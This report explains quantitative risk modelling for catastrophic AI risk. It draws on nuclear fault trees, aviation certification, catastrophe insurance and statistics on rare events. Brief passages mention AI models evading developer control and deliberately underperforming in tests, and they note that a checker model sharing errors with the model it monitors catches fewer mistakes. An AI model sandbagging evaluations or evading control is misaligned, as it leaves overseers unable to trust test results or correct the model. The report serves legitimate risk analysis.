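# Quantitative Models of Catastrophic AI Risk: What Statistics and Machine Learning Can and Cannot Supply

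## What would a quantitative paradigm have to provide?

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating in numbers how likely harmful events are and how much damage they would do. Engineers use it to design reactors and aircraft, and insurers use it to price hurricane cover. Researchers and governments now want something comparable for catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence causes or enables mass death or very large damage. That could happen through misuse (a terrorist gets expert help with a pathogen), through accident, or through loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases.

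A statistical model is a mathematical description of how data arise, with adjustable numbers that an analyst fits to observations. Machine learning also fits numbers, often billions of them, to data, and the resulting program follows patterns that no programmer wrote down. Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images, sound or code. A language model is generative AI that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Because "model" has many meanings in this field, this report uses "risk model" for a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step, and "AI model" for the software.

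### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke a risk analysis into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Take an imaginary AI service with three ways of going wrong. The numbers are invented.

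| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Yearly probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long outage | 0.2 | $10 million | 0.2101 |
| Wave of automated fraud | 0.01 | $1 billion | 0.0101 |
| Attack that blacks out a region | 0.0001 | $100 billion | 0.0001 |

The last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. This sum is valid if the scenarios do not overlap. Plotting it against the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve.

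Many engineers use a shorter definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequence, or expected loss. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives this definition alongside the set of triplets. For the imaginary service, the expected loss is $22 million a year, about the cost of two outages. That figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the list includes a $100 billion loss. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence because the product makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

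### Rare, very large and nonlinear

The objection matters most for low-probability, high-impact risks. Suppose a steady hazard costs society $1 billion every year, while a rare hazard has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss and otherwise costs nothing. Both have an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

An analyst can measure the steady hazard from a few years of accounts. The rare hazard, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, has a 97% chance (0.999³⁰) of causing no loss in thirty years. If its yearly chance were 1 in 100, thirty years without a loss would still have a 74% chance. Such a record barely helps the analyst tell the two probabilities apart. The analyst therefore has to estimate the probability another way, usually by working out how the event could happen. The two hazards also require different preparation. A fund that takes in $1 billion a year covers the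 steady hazard indefinitely, but if the trillion-dollar loss struck in year thirty, the fund would cover only 3% of it.

AI risk may also be nonlinear, meaning that a small change in a cause can produce a jump in the effect. A river that rises to ten centimetres below the top of a levee does no damage, but another twenty centimetres floods the town. Nobody could have estimated the size of that flood from years of readings below the top. A milder version appears when many steps must all succeed. If an attack needs ten independent steps and each works half the time, the attack works about once in 1,000 attempts. If each step works 60% of the time, the attack works about six times as often.

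Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, expect this kind of amplification when harm spreads through connected systems. They add that an AI system, unlike a levee, can discover ways of failing that its designers never considered.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, including not knowing which model of the process is right. Tossing a bent coin involves both. Before anyone tosses it, nobody knows how often it lands heads. Ten thousand tosses would remove almost all of that epistemic uncertainty, but the result of the next toss would still be random.

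Kaplan and Garrick made a closely related distinction in different terms. They used "frequency" for how often an event would occur over many repetitions, which is a fact about the world, and "probability" for a degree of belief. Their fuller definition of risk replaces each *p* with a probability curve over the possible frequencies. The single risk curve becomes a family of curves, so an analyst can report, for example, 90% confidence that losses above a given size occur no more often than once in 500 years.

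The distinction changes what a risk estimate implies. Suppose two analysts both put the chance that an AI system causes a disaster this year at 1 in 1,000. The first believes that each copy of the system fails independently at that rate. The second sees a 10% chance that all copies share a hidden flaw, which would make each fail at a rate of 1 in 100, and a 90% chance that there is no flaw and none will fail. They agree on the risk from a single copy, but only the second has a reason to look for a flaw. They also disagree about the risk from many copies. With a hundred in use, the chance of two or more disasters in the year is about 0.5% on the first view and 2.6% on the second, because a shared flaw would affect every copy.

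Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that epistemic uncertainty dominates in AI, because the historical record is short and outside researchers have limited access to the most advanced models. A deeper cause is that an optimisation procedure fits a modern AI model's internal numbers to data. Developers do not assemble the model from parts with known functions, so they have no blueprint from which to derive its behaviour.

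Kaplan and Garrick thought that an analyst with too little data has to use probability, because statistics handles data and probability handles the lack of it. They also held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk. That is hard to rely on when evidence is thin, since the answer then depends heavily on what each person assumed beforehand. Wisakanto and colleagues are more cautious about events with little or no record, and ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of point probabilities. A band of "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000" is less specific and easier to defend, but it doesn't help with a decision that depends on where in the band the true probability lies.

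### Five requirements

A quantitative paradigm is more than a collection of estimates. It is a method that different people can share, apply to the same hazard and argue about in the same terms. For catastrophic AI risk it would need:

1. a list of scenarios, with some allowance for those that nobody has thought of;
2. a model that leads from cause to loss;
3. data or theory that fixes the numbers in that model;
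4. a test of the model against outcomes, or against other evidence that did not go into building it;
5. a use in decisions.

Listing the scenarios is harder than it looks. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, complained that possible accidents are endless, so any list leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick answered that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted accidents too. They also proposed putting unlisted accidents in an extra category, "other", and estimating its probability from the fact that none has happened yet. This works tolerably for machines that run for decades in much the same form. But AI developers replace their models with more capable ones every year or so, and the absence of such accidents with an old model is weak evidence about its successor.

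The range of things that can go wrong is also far wider for AI than for a reactor, which has a single purpose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, where participants suspected that many present methods give only a lower bound on the risk because they cover a small selection of scenarios.

Much current work on AI stops short of the step from cause to loss. Kaplan and Garrick separated a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk it creates. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it depends on whether one uses a rowboat or a liner. An AI model's skill at writing malicious software is likewise a hazard, and how much harm follows depends on who has access, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat scores on capability tests as inputs to a risk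 model. They define risk modelling as scenario building (mapping the causal steps from hazard to harm) combined with risk estimation (assigning a likelihood and a severity to those steps). They found that most existing work does one without the other.

Numbers for the steps can come from experiments, records of past incidents or expert judgement. Theory sometimes helps too, as when physics limits how far a flood can spread. Testing a model is harder for AI than for insurance because the events of interest have not occurred, whereas an actuary can compare a flood model with records of past floods.

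Kaplan and Garrick insisted that risk analysis exists only to inform decisions, and that no risk is acceptable without considering the benefits and the alternatives. The decision determines how accurate the numbers must be. A regulator setting a limit needs roughly the right value, while a company choosing between two safeguards only needs to know which one reduces the risk more.

A tool can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, someone might measure very precisely how often a language model answers a dangerous question and still not know what happens after it answers.

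### What the law already demands

Companies already have legal reasons to want such a method. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra ones for models that carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed this chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on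 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories to the European Commission's code commit to model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but names no method. The estimates need not be numerical, since the permitted formats include a score such as "moderate" or "critical" as well as a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The code also lists chain reactions, and harm out of proportion to the number of actors behind it, among the features of systemic risk. It therefore covers nonlinear risks but leaves providers to work out how to model them. The requirement could become more demanding if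 researchers settled on a quantitative method, because providers would then find it hard to argue that a one-word rating was state of the art.

California took a different route. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage of more than $1 billion. (Summaries often shorten this to 50 deaths, which is narrower than the statute.) A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

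- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model.

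The Californian definition includes the scenarios and consequences of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets but omits likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The definition also sets a minimum loss without grading losses above it, so a $2 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss fall into the same class. The omission was deliberate, or at least known to legislators. *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for members, stated that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only obliged developers to explain whether and how they assess such risks.

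Researchers had no agreed method to give lawmakers in any case. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling or on best practice. Their admission carries some weight because several of them build such models, and the two leading proposals they compare are partly their own work. Researchers disagree even on whether a risk model should be a fault tree, an event tree, a Bayesian network or some other diagram of cause and effect, and when two groups model the same scenario in different forms, their results are hard to compare. Workshop participants came closer to agreeing that the field should expect to need several risk models and not a single unified one. A shared paradigm might then consist of common rules for building and comparing risk models rather than a standard model.

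## How do other industries put numbers on rare disasters?

Engineers and insurers usually estimate the chance of a disaster from smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as a pump failing to start or a storm crossing a coast, rather than from the number of past disasters. They use logic or physics to work out how these events could lead to a disaster. The nuclear industry has done this most thoroughly, and it has run long enough that its predictions can be compared with real accidents.

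### Fault trees and event trees

In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works, which ran plutonium reactors for the American government, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the chance of each, and combining those estimates into the chance of the whole disaster. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that General Electric gave up on realistic figures within eight months, partly because its statisticians didn't know the reactors and its engineers didn't know the statistics. In the 1960s a contractor tried again and put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶, the lower of which means one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

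Better tools came from missile and aircraft engineering. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system either works or doesn't. A fault tree starts with a system failure and works back through the smaller faults that could have caused it. If any one of several faults could cause the failure, an OR gate joins them, and the analyst adds their probabilities (a good approximation when they are small). If all of them must occur, an AND gate joins them, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the faults are independent.

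Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and needs only one. Each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a technician fitting the same wrong part twice. Write *q* for the chance that one pump fails and β for the shared fraction:

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 5 in 100,000

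That is about fifty times the first answer. A third pump barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

| Pumps installed | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 5 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 5 in 100,000 |

Engineers call these common-cause failures. The American nuclear regulator of the 1960s blamed them for much of the error in the contractor's estimate.

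The analyst then enters the fault tree's result into the event tree. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the pumps then have a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing, this path leads to a meltdown about once in 20 million reactor-years. The analyst repeats this for thousands of paths and adds up the results.

### The 1975 study and its critics

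Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the first full application of the method, which took about sixty people three years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and judged that its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way. The team then estimated deaths using 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. It concluded that a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was.

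The operating record could not confirm the core-melt estimate. Commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. The chance of a record with no melts was 99% if the estimate was right, but still 82% if the true rate was twenty times higher.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They found thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failure. Other flaws pushed the estimate upwards, such as the Rasmussen team's decision to give operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Science Applications,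 Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defends the study and argues that its central estimate was probably too pessimistic, but concedes that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

Lewis and his colleagues nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They advised against relying on absolute probabilities without adequate data, but thought the trees were worth drawing even without it, because they show which sequences of failures lead to an accident. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the core-melt rate was well below the limit already known from experience.

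The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its normal pumps stopped, and the backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it was closed. Thomas Wellock's short history for the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the accident with rescuing the method, because Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk when regulators worried mostly about large pipe breaks. The accident supported the team's ranking of dangers, but a single event was little evidence for or against the 1-in-20,000 figure.

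### Predictions against accidents

There is more evidence now, but analysts disagree about how to interpret it. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counted eight commercial reactors with significant fuel melting in 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Manufacturers of newer reactors have claimed rates between 1 and 7 per 10 million reactor-years. Raju calculated that, even if the three Fukushima meltdowns are counted as one accident, the record all but rules out a true rate as low as 1 per 10 million.

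That comparison is weaker evidence against the claims than it looks, because the accidents happened in older designs than those the claims cover. Raju replies that his conclusion holds even under generous assumptions about improving safety. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) made a closer comparison, using estimates for existing plants. They took the pessimistic end of the range, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and found that it implied roughly one core-damage accident, whereas the world had seen three to five. They cautioned that such small numbers support no broad conclusion.

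The NRC objects to pooling data from the world's reactors because their designs, sites and rules differ so much. American water-cooled reactors had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, while recent risk studies of individual American plants have a median estimate of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17%, so the American record neither refutes nor confirms the estimates.

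Fukushima is the hardest case for the method's defenders. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent 1-in-10 chance of failing in a year, the probability of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion. No competent analyst would have assumed independence in a flood, but Sornette and his co-authors point out that standard studies treated a plant as a nearly closed system and looked at one reactor at a time, while the tsunami struck several at once. They also compared the damage from 99 nuclear incidents with the classic risk curves and found that losses above $1 billion had occurred about a hundred times as often as predicted.

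The inputs lower down the tree are far better tested than the total calculated from them. The NRC found that the failure rates of components in operation were generally consistent with the values in earlier risk studies. Pumps and valves fail often enough for their failures to be counted, and a pump at one plant is much like a pump at another. For common-cause failures, the NRC keeps a database of events from which analysts estimate quantities such as β.

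### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators start from an acceptable accident rate and use it to set limits for individual failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, failures of aircraft systems should cause fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may therefore occur at most once in a billion flight hours. The figure of 100 is a working assumption rather than a count from a particular aircraft.

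A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours, so testing cannot demonstrate the rate directly, as the next section explains. Manufacturers calculate it instead. If an aircraft crashes only when three systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, multiplying the three rates gives one crash in a billion hours. As with the pumps, this calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

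Regulators therefore don't rely on the calculation alone. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the aircraft can still fly and land safely. Manufacturers must also show that an aircraft can climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) lists further principles, including backup systems and isolating systems from one another, and warns that one principle alone is rarely enough. Isolation makes the assumption that systems fail independently more accurate. The single-failure rule protects passengers if an engineer's estimate for one part is badly wrong.

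Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, because of a design that did not follow the rule. In each crash, flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor. The crashes killed 346 people. Engineers had expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it quickly.

According to Touzet and colleagues, the US Navy's submarine safety programme accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify by observation, measurement or test, and excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because nobody can verify them.

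### How insurers simulate catastrophes

An insurer in Florida can't set hurricane premiums from its own claims, because a few decades of records may contain no direct hit on Miami. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 bankrupted several companies whose prices rested on past losses. Insurers have since relied on catastrophe models, which are computer programs that follow a chain from hazard to loss. For one warehouse and one simulated storm, with invented numbers, the chain runs as follows:

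1. Hazard: the storm's track and pressure imply a wind of 200 km/h at the warehouse.
2. Exposure: the insurer's records list a steel-framed building worth $10 million at that address.
3. Vulnerability: a curve fitted to engineering tests and old claims gives 20% damage for such a building in such a wind, or $2 million.
4. Loss: the owner bears the first $500,000, so the insurer pays $1.5 million.

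The program repeats this for every insured building and for a large set of simulated storms, often covering 10,000 or more simulated years. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, estimates a quantity by drawing many random samples from a model. Sorting the total losses for each year by size gives the kind of risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick described. In a set of 10,000 years, for example, losses at least as large as the fiftieth-largest total are expected about once in 200 years.

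The method can make good use of a short record because it divides the problem into parts and estimates each from different evidence. Modellers learn how often storms form from a century of weather records, how winds weaken over land from physics, and how roofs break from thousands of insurance claims. They can then simulate a plausible storm over a city that has never had one. But the simulated years add no new evidence, so if the modeller's estimate of how often severe storms occur is off by half, that error affects all 10,000 simulated years.

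Insurers have tried to extend this approach to cyberattacks, with more difficulty. Touzet and colleagues report that companies seldom disclose breaches, attackers adapt to defences, and one attack can spread through many connected firms. Common methods express the risk in dollars, but they often assume that inputs are independent and extreme values are rare. Either assumption can hide the largest losses.

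### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

These methods worked where analysts could list the components, where physics or engineering limited what the components could do, where many small failures preceded the large ones, and where the technology changed slowly.

An AI model fails the first condition because it has no parts with known functions, but the system around it does have such parts. A company can list its access controls, content filters, monitoring programs and human approvals, and draw a fault tree for them. The difficulty is estimating β. Unlike pumps, which wear out separately, two copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake when given the same input. Suppose one AI model carries out tasks and another checks them, and each errs in 1 case in 1,000. If half of their errors are shared, both err in about 1 case in 2,000, and the checker catches only half of the mistakes.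 Nuclear engineers already face a version of this problem with digital controls, and *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the pump formula to such software. Two AI models from different companies might share fewer flaws than two copies of one model, but how many fewer would have to be measured.

Physics is less useful for modeling AI risk than for modeling hurricanes. A storm has limited energy and doesn't target weak buildings, while people who misuse AI look for weaknesses and change their methods when a developer blocks one. An AI model may also behave differently when tested, and Touzet and colleagues warn that risk models will become less reliable if AI models routinely underperform on purpose in tests. Physics still applies to later steps on the path to harm, such as the spread of a pathogen or the stability of a power grid,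 so analysts can borrow established models for those steps.

*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, describes how analysts reviewed 19,400 reports of events at American plants from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors to a serious accident, 52 of them significant. To judge how close a precursor came to disaster, an analyst takes the failures that occurred as given and uses the event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. AI models make mistakes every day, so there are many possible precursors to study, but without an accepted event tree they can't be converted into probabilities in this way. A chatbot that invents a legal case and an agent that deletes a database are both failures, but nobody knows how much either adds to the probability of a catastrophe.

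The fourth problem is the pace of change. Even Rasmussen's team refused to multiply its result by 1,000 to predict meltdowns in the year 2000, because reactors built over the next 25 years would differ from those it had studied. But new reactors use pumps and valves with long service histories, so most of the old data remain useful. A developer training a more capable AI model has no similar set of failure rates to carry over from earlier models.

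Despite these limits, a fault tree for an AI system can expose a missing safeguard or an implausible assumption of independence, much as the 1975 trees drew attention to small leaks. Later sections discuss attempts to adapt the method to the path from AI capability to harm.

### What insurers did about AI

Several insurers began to limit their exposure to AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers adopt, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

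The reasons reported at the time match the conditions above. One underwriter told the newspaper that the output of AI models was too much of a black box. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a fault in one AI system that caused 10,000 losses at once.

The second problem is worse for an insurer, as a simple example shows. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never pay more than $25 million in a year, and it can set a premium with confidence. If all the firms use one AI model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once in a thousand years. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer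 now needs $10 billion in reserve.

An exclusion is therefore weak evidence that insurers think a catastrophe is likely. They may only lack a way to price the risk or the capital to bear it. Similarly, a nuclear company can sincerely think an accident very unlikely and still refuse to risk bankruptcy over it, so the industry's stance in debates over liability is weak evidence for Raju's view that it doesn't believe its own accident probabilities.

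Some insurers moved the other way. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The cover might apply, for instance, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer can measure that drop against an agreed baseline within weeks, but it can't measure the chance of mass death this way.

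## What can statistics infer from few or no past disasters?

A record without disasters still limits how frequent they can be. Suppose a hazard has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p*, a statistician asks how large it could be before such a clean record became a 1-in-20 fluke:

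(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is called the rule of three. A surgeon who performs 300 operations without a death can put the death rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 operations in a row without a death would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

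No AI catastrophe has happened in the roughly four years since ChatGPT brought generative AI to the public in late 2022. The rule of three therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/4, or 0.75, catastrophes a year. If the rate were one a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be about 2%, so the record is decent evidence against a rate that high. If it were one every two years, the chance would be 14%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

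Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. If people have had a trillion conversations with AI models without a catastrophe, the upper limit is 3 in a trillion per conversation. But if they have another trillion next year, the upper limit on the expected number of catastrophes that year is three.

### Testing software for a billion hours

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is within aviation's limit of one per billion flight hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. The thousand-aircraft fleet in the previous section would need about 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

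In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether debugging could shorten the wait. Programmers normally test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test again, and they can extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years,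 because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures.

One exception was a system that receives a single input a day and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, which would need little more than a year of testing. Even an AI model that makes only a few consequential decisions a month may not qualify, because somebody has to judge whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

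In the same year, two British and Italian specialists in software reliability reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which means starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that for an observer who starts with no opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another *t* hours:

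P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 1% chance of running another 99,000. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than this record.

One possible source is the developer's history. If a development method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, then under the same kind of ignorance the next one has a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, if a company has released eight AI models without a catastrophe, the ninth has a 90% chance of being safe. The remaining 10% reflects the short record rather than any sign of danger. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this calculation was probably optimistic, because it treats each new product as similar to the old ones and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

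Engineers in other fields can also test beyond the expected stress. A bridge that holds twice the normal traffic will hold normal traffic. Software lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when a load gets too high.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation, and the program that checks the system's outputs, could be trusted. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

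### Adding prior knowledge cautiously

Bayesian methods can combine testing with other evidence, but they require a complete prior distribution, which few people can justify. When there are no recorded failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value", and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

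Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. Now suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 10% just above the human rate, since a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the clean miles have to multiply them by 2.1:

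n = ln(2.1) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

The reduction in required testing comes entirely from the prior belief. For a car, that belief might rest on a simple backup system that stops the vehicle and that engineers can verify by ordinary means. It is hard to think of anything comparable that would justify 90% confidence that a new AI model won't contribute to a catastrophe. Still, the method forces assessors to state their prior belief openly, and it is much more practical for modest claims. For a farm vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure could be enough.

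Their results on software updates matter more for AI. Suppose the company replaces the first version of the car after its 69 million clean miles. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain. The last figure is higher than the old version's because the assessor's confidence in the original design no longer carries over in full.

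The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real hazard. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still be far too optimistic. An AI company that counted "safety failures" without separating needless refusals from dangerous answers would have the same problem.

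### Disasters that leave no one to record them

Human extinction raises a further problem, since nobody can find it in their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that historical records therefore understate the risk from events that could have ended the human line. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 1-in-2 chance of happening in each million years, and humans survive one such eruption in ten. Among the histories that still contain humans, the share with an eruption is:

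(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

That is 5.5 times lower than the true chance. No one alive can find a past example of an event that would certainly kill everyone, however common such events are. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates of how likely these events are deserve no confidence.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this leaves out half of the evidence, because survival itself suggests that the rate is low. For example, suppose survivors find one eruption in eleven periods of a million years each. We can see the effect of survival by comparing two possible values for the true chance of an eruption.

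| | True chance 1 in 2 | True chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Among survivors, a record of one eruption is about four times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 2 as if it is 1 in 11, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But a species facing a 1 in 2 chance would almost never have lasted so long. Together, these two facts favour 1 in 11 by a factor of about 70, so the observed frequency was a good guide.

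Thomas also imagines a historian on Mars who studies the Earth but was never in danger from its eruptions. She would estimate their rate in the ordinary way, and he sees no reason why a historian on Earth with the same facts should reach a different answer. This argument depends on a disputed view of how to reason when the number of observers depends on the outcome, and he expects objections to it. Still, his arithmetic shows that the original argument is incomplete, because calculating what survivors would see, given that they survived, is only one step towards estimating the rate.

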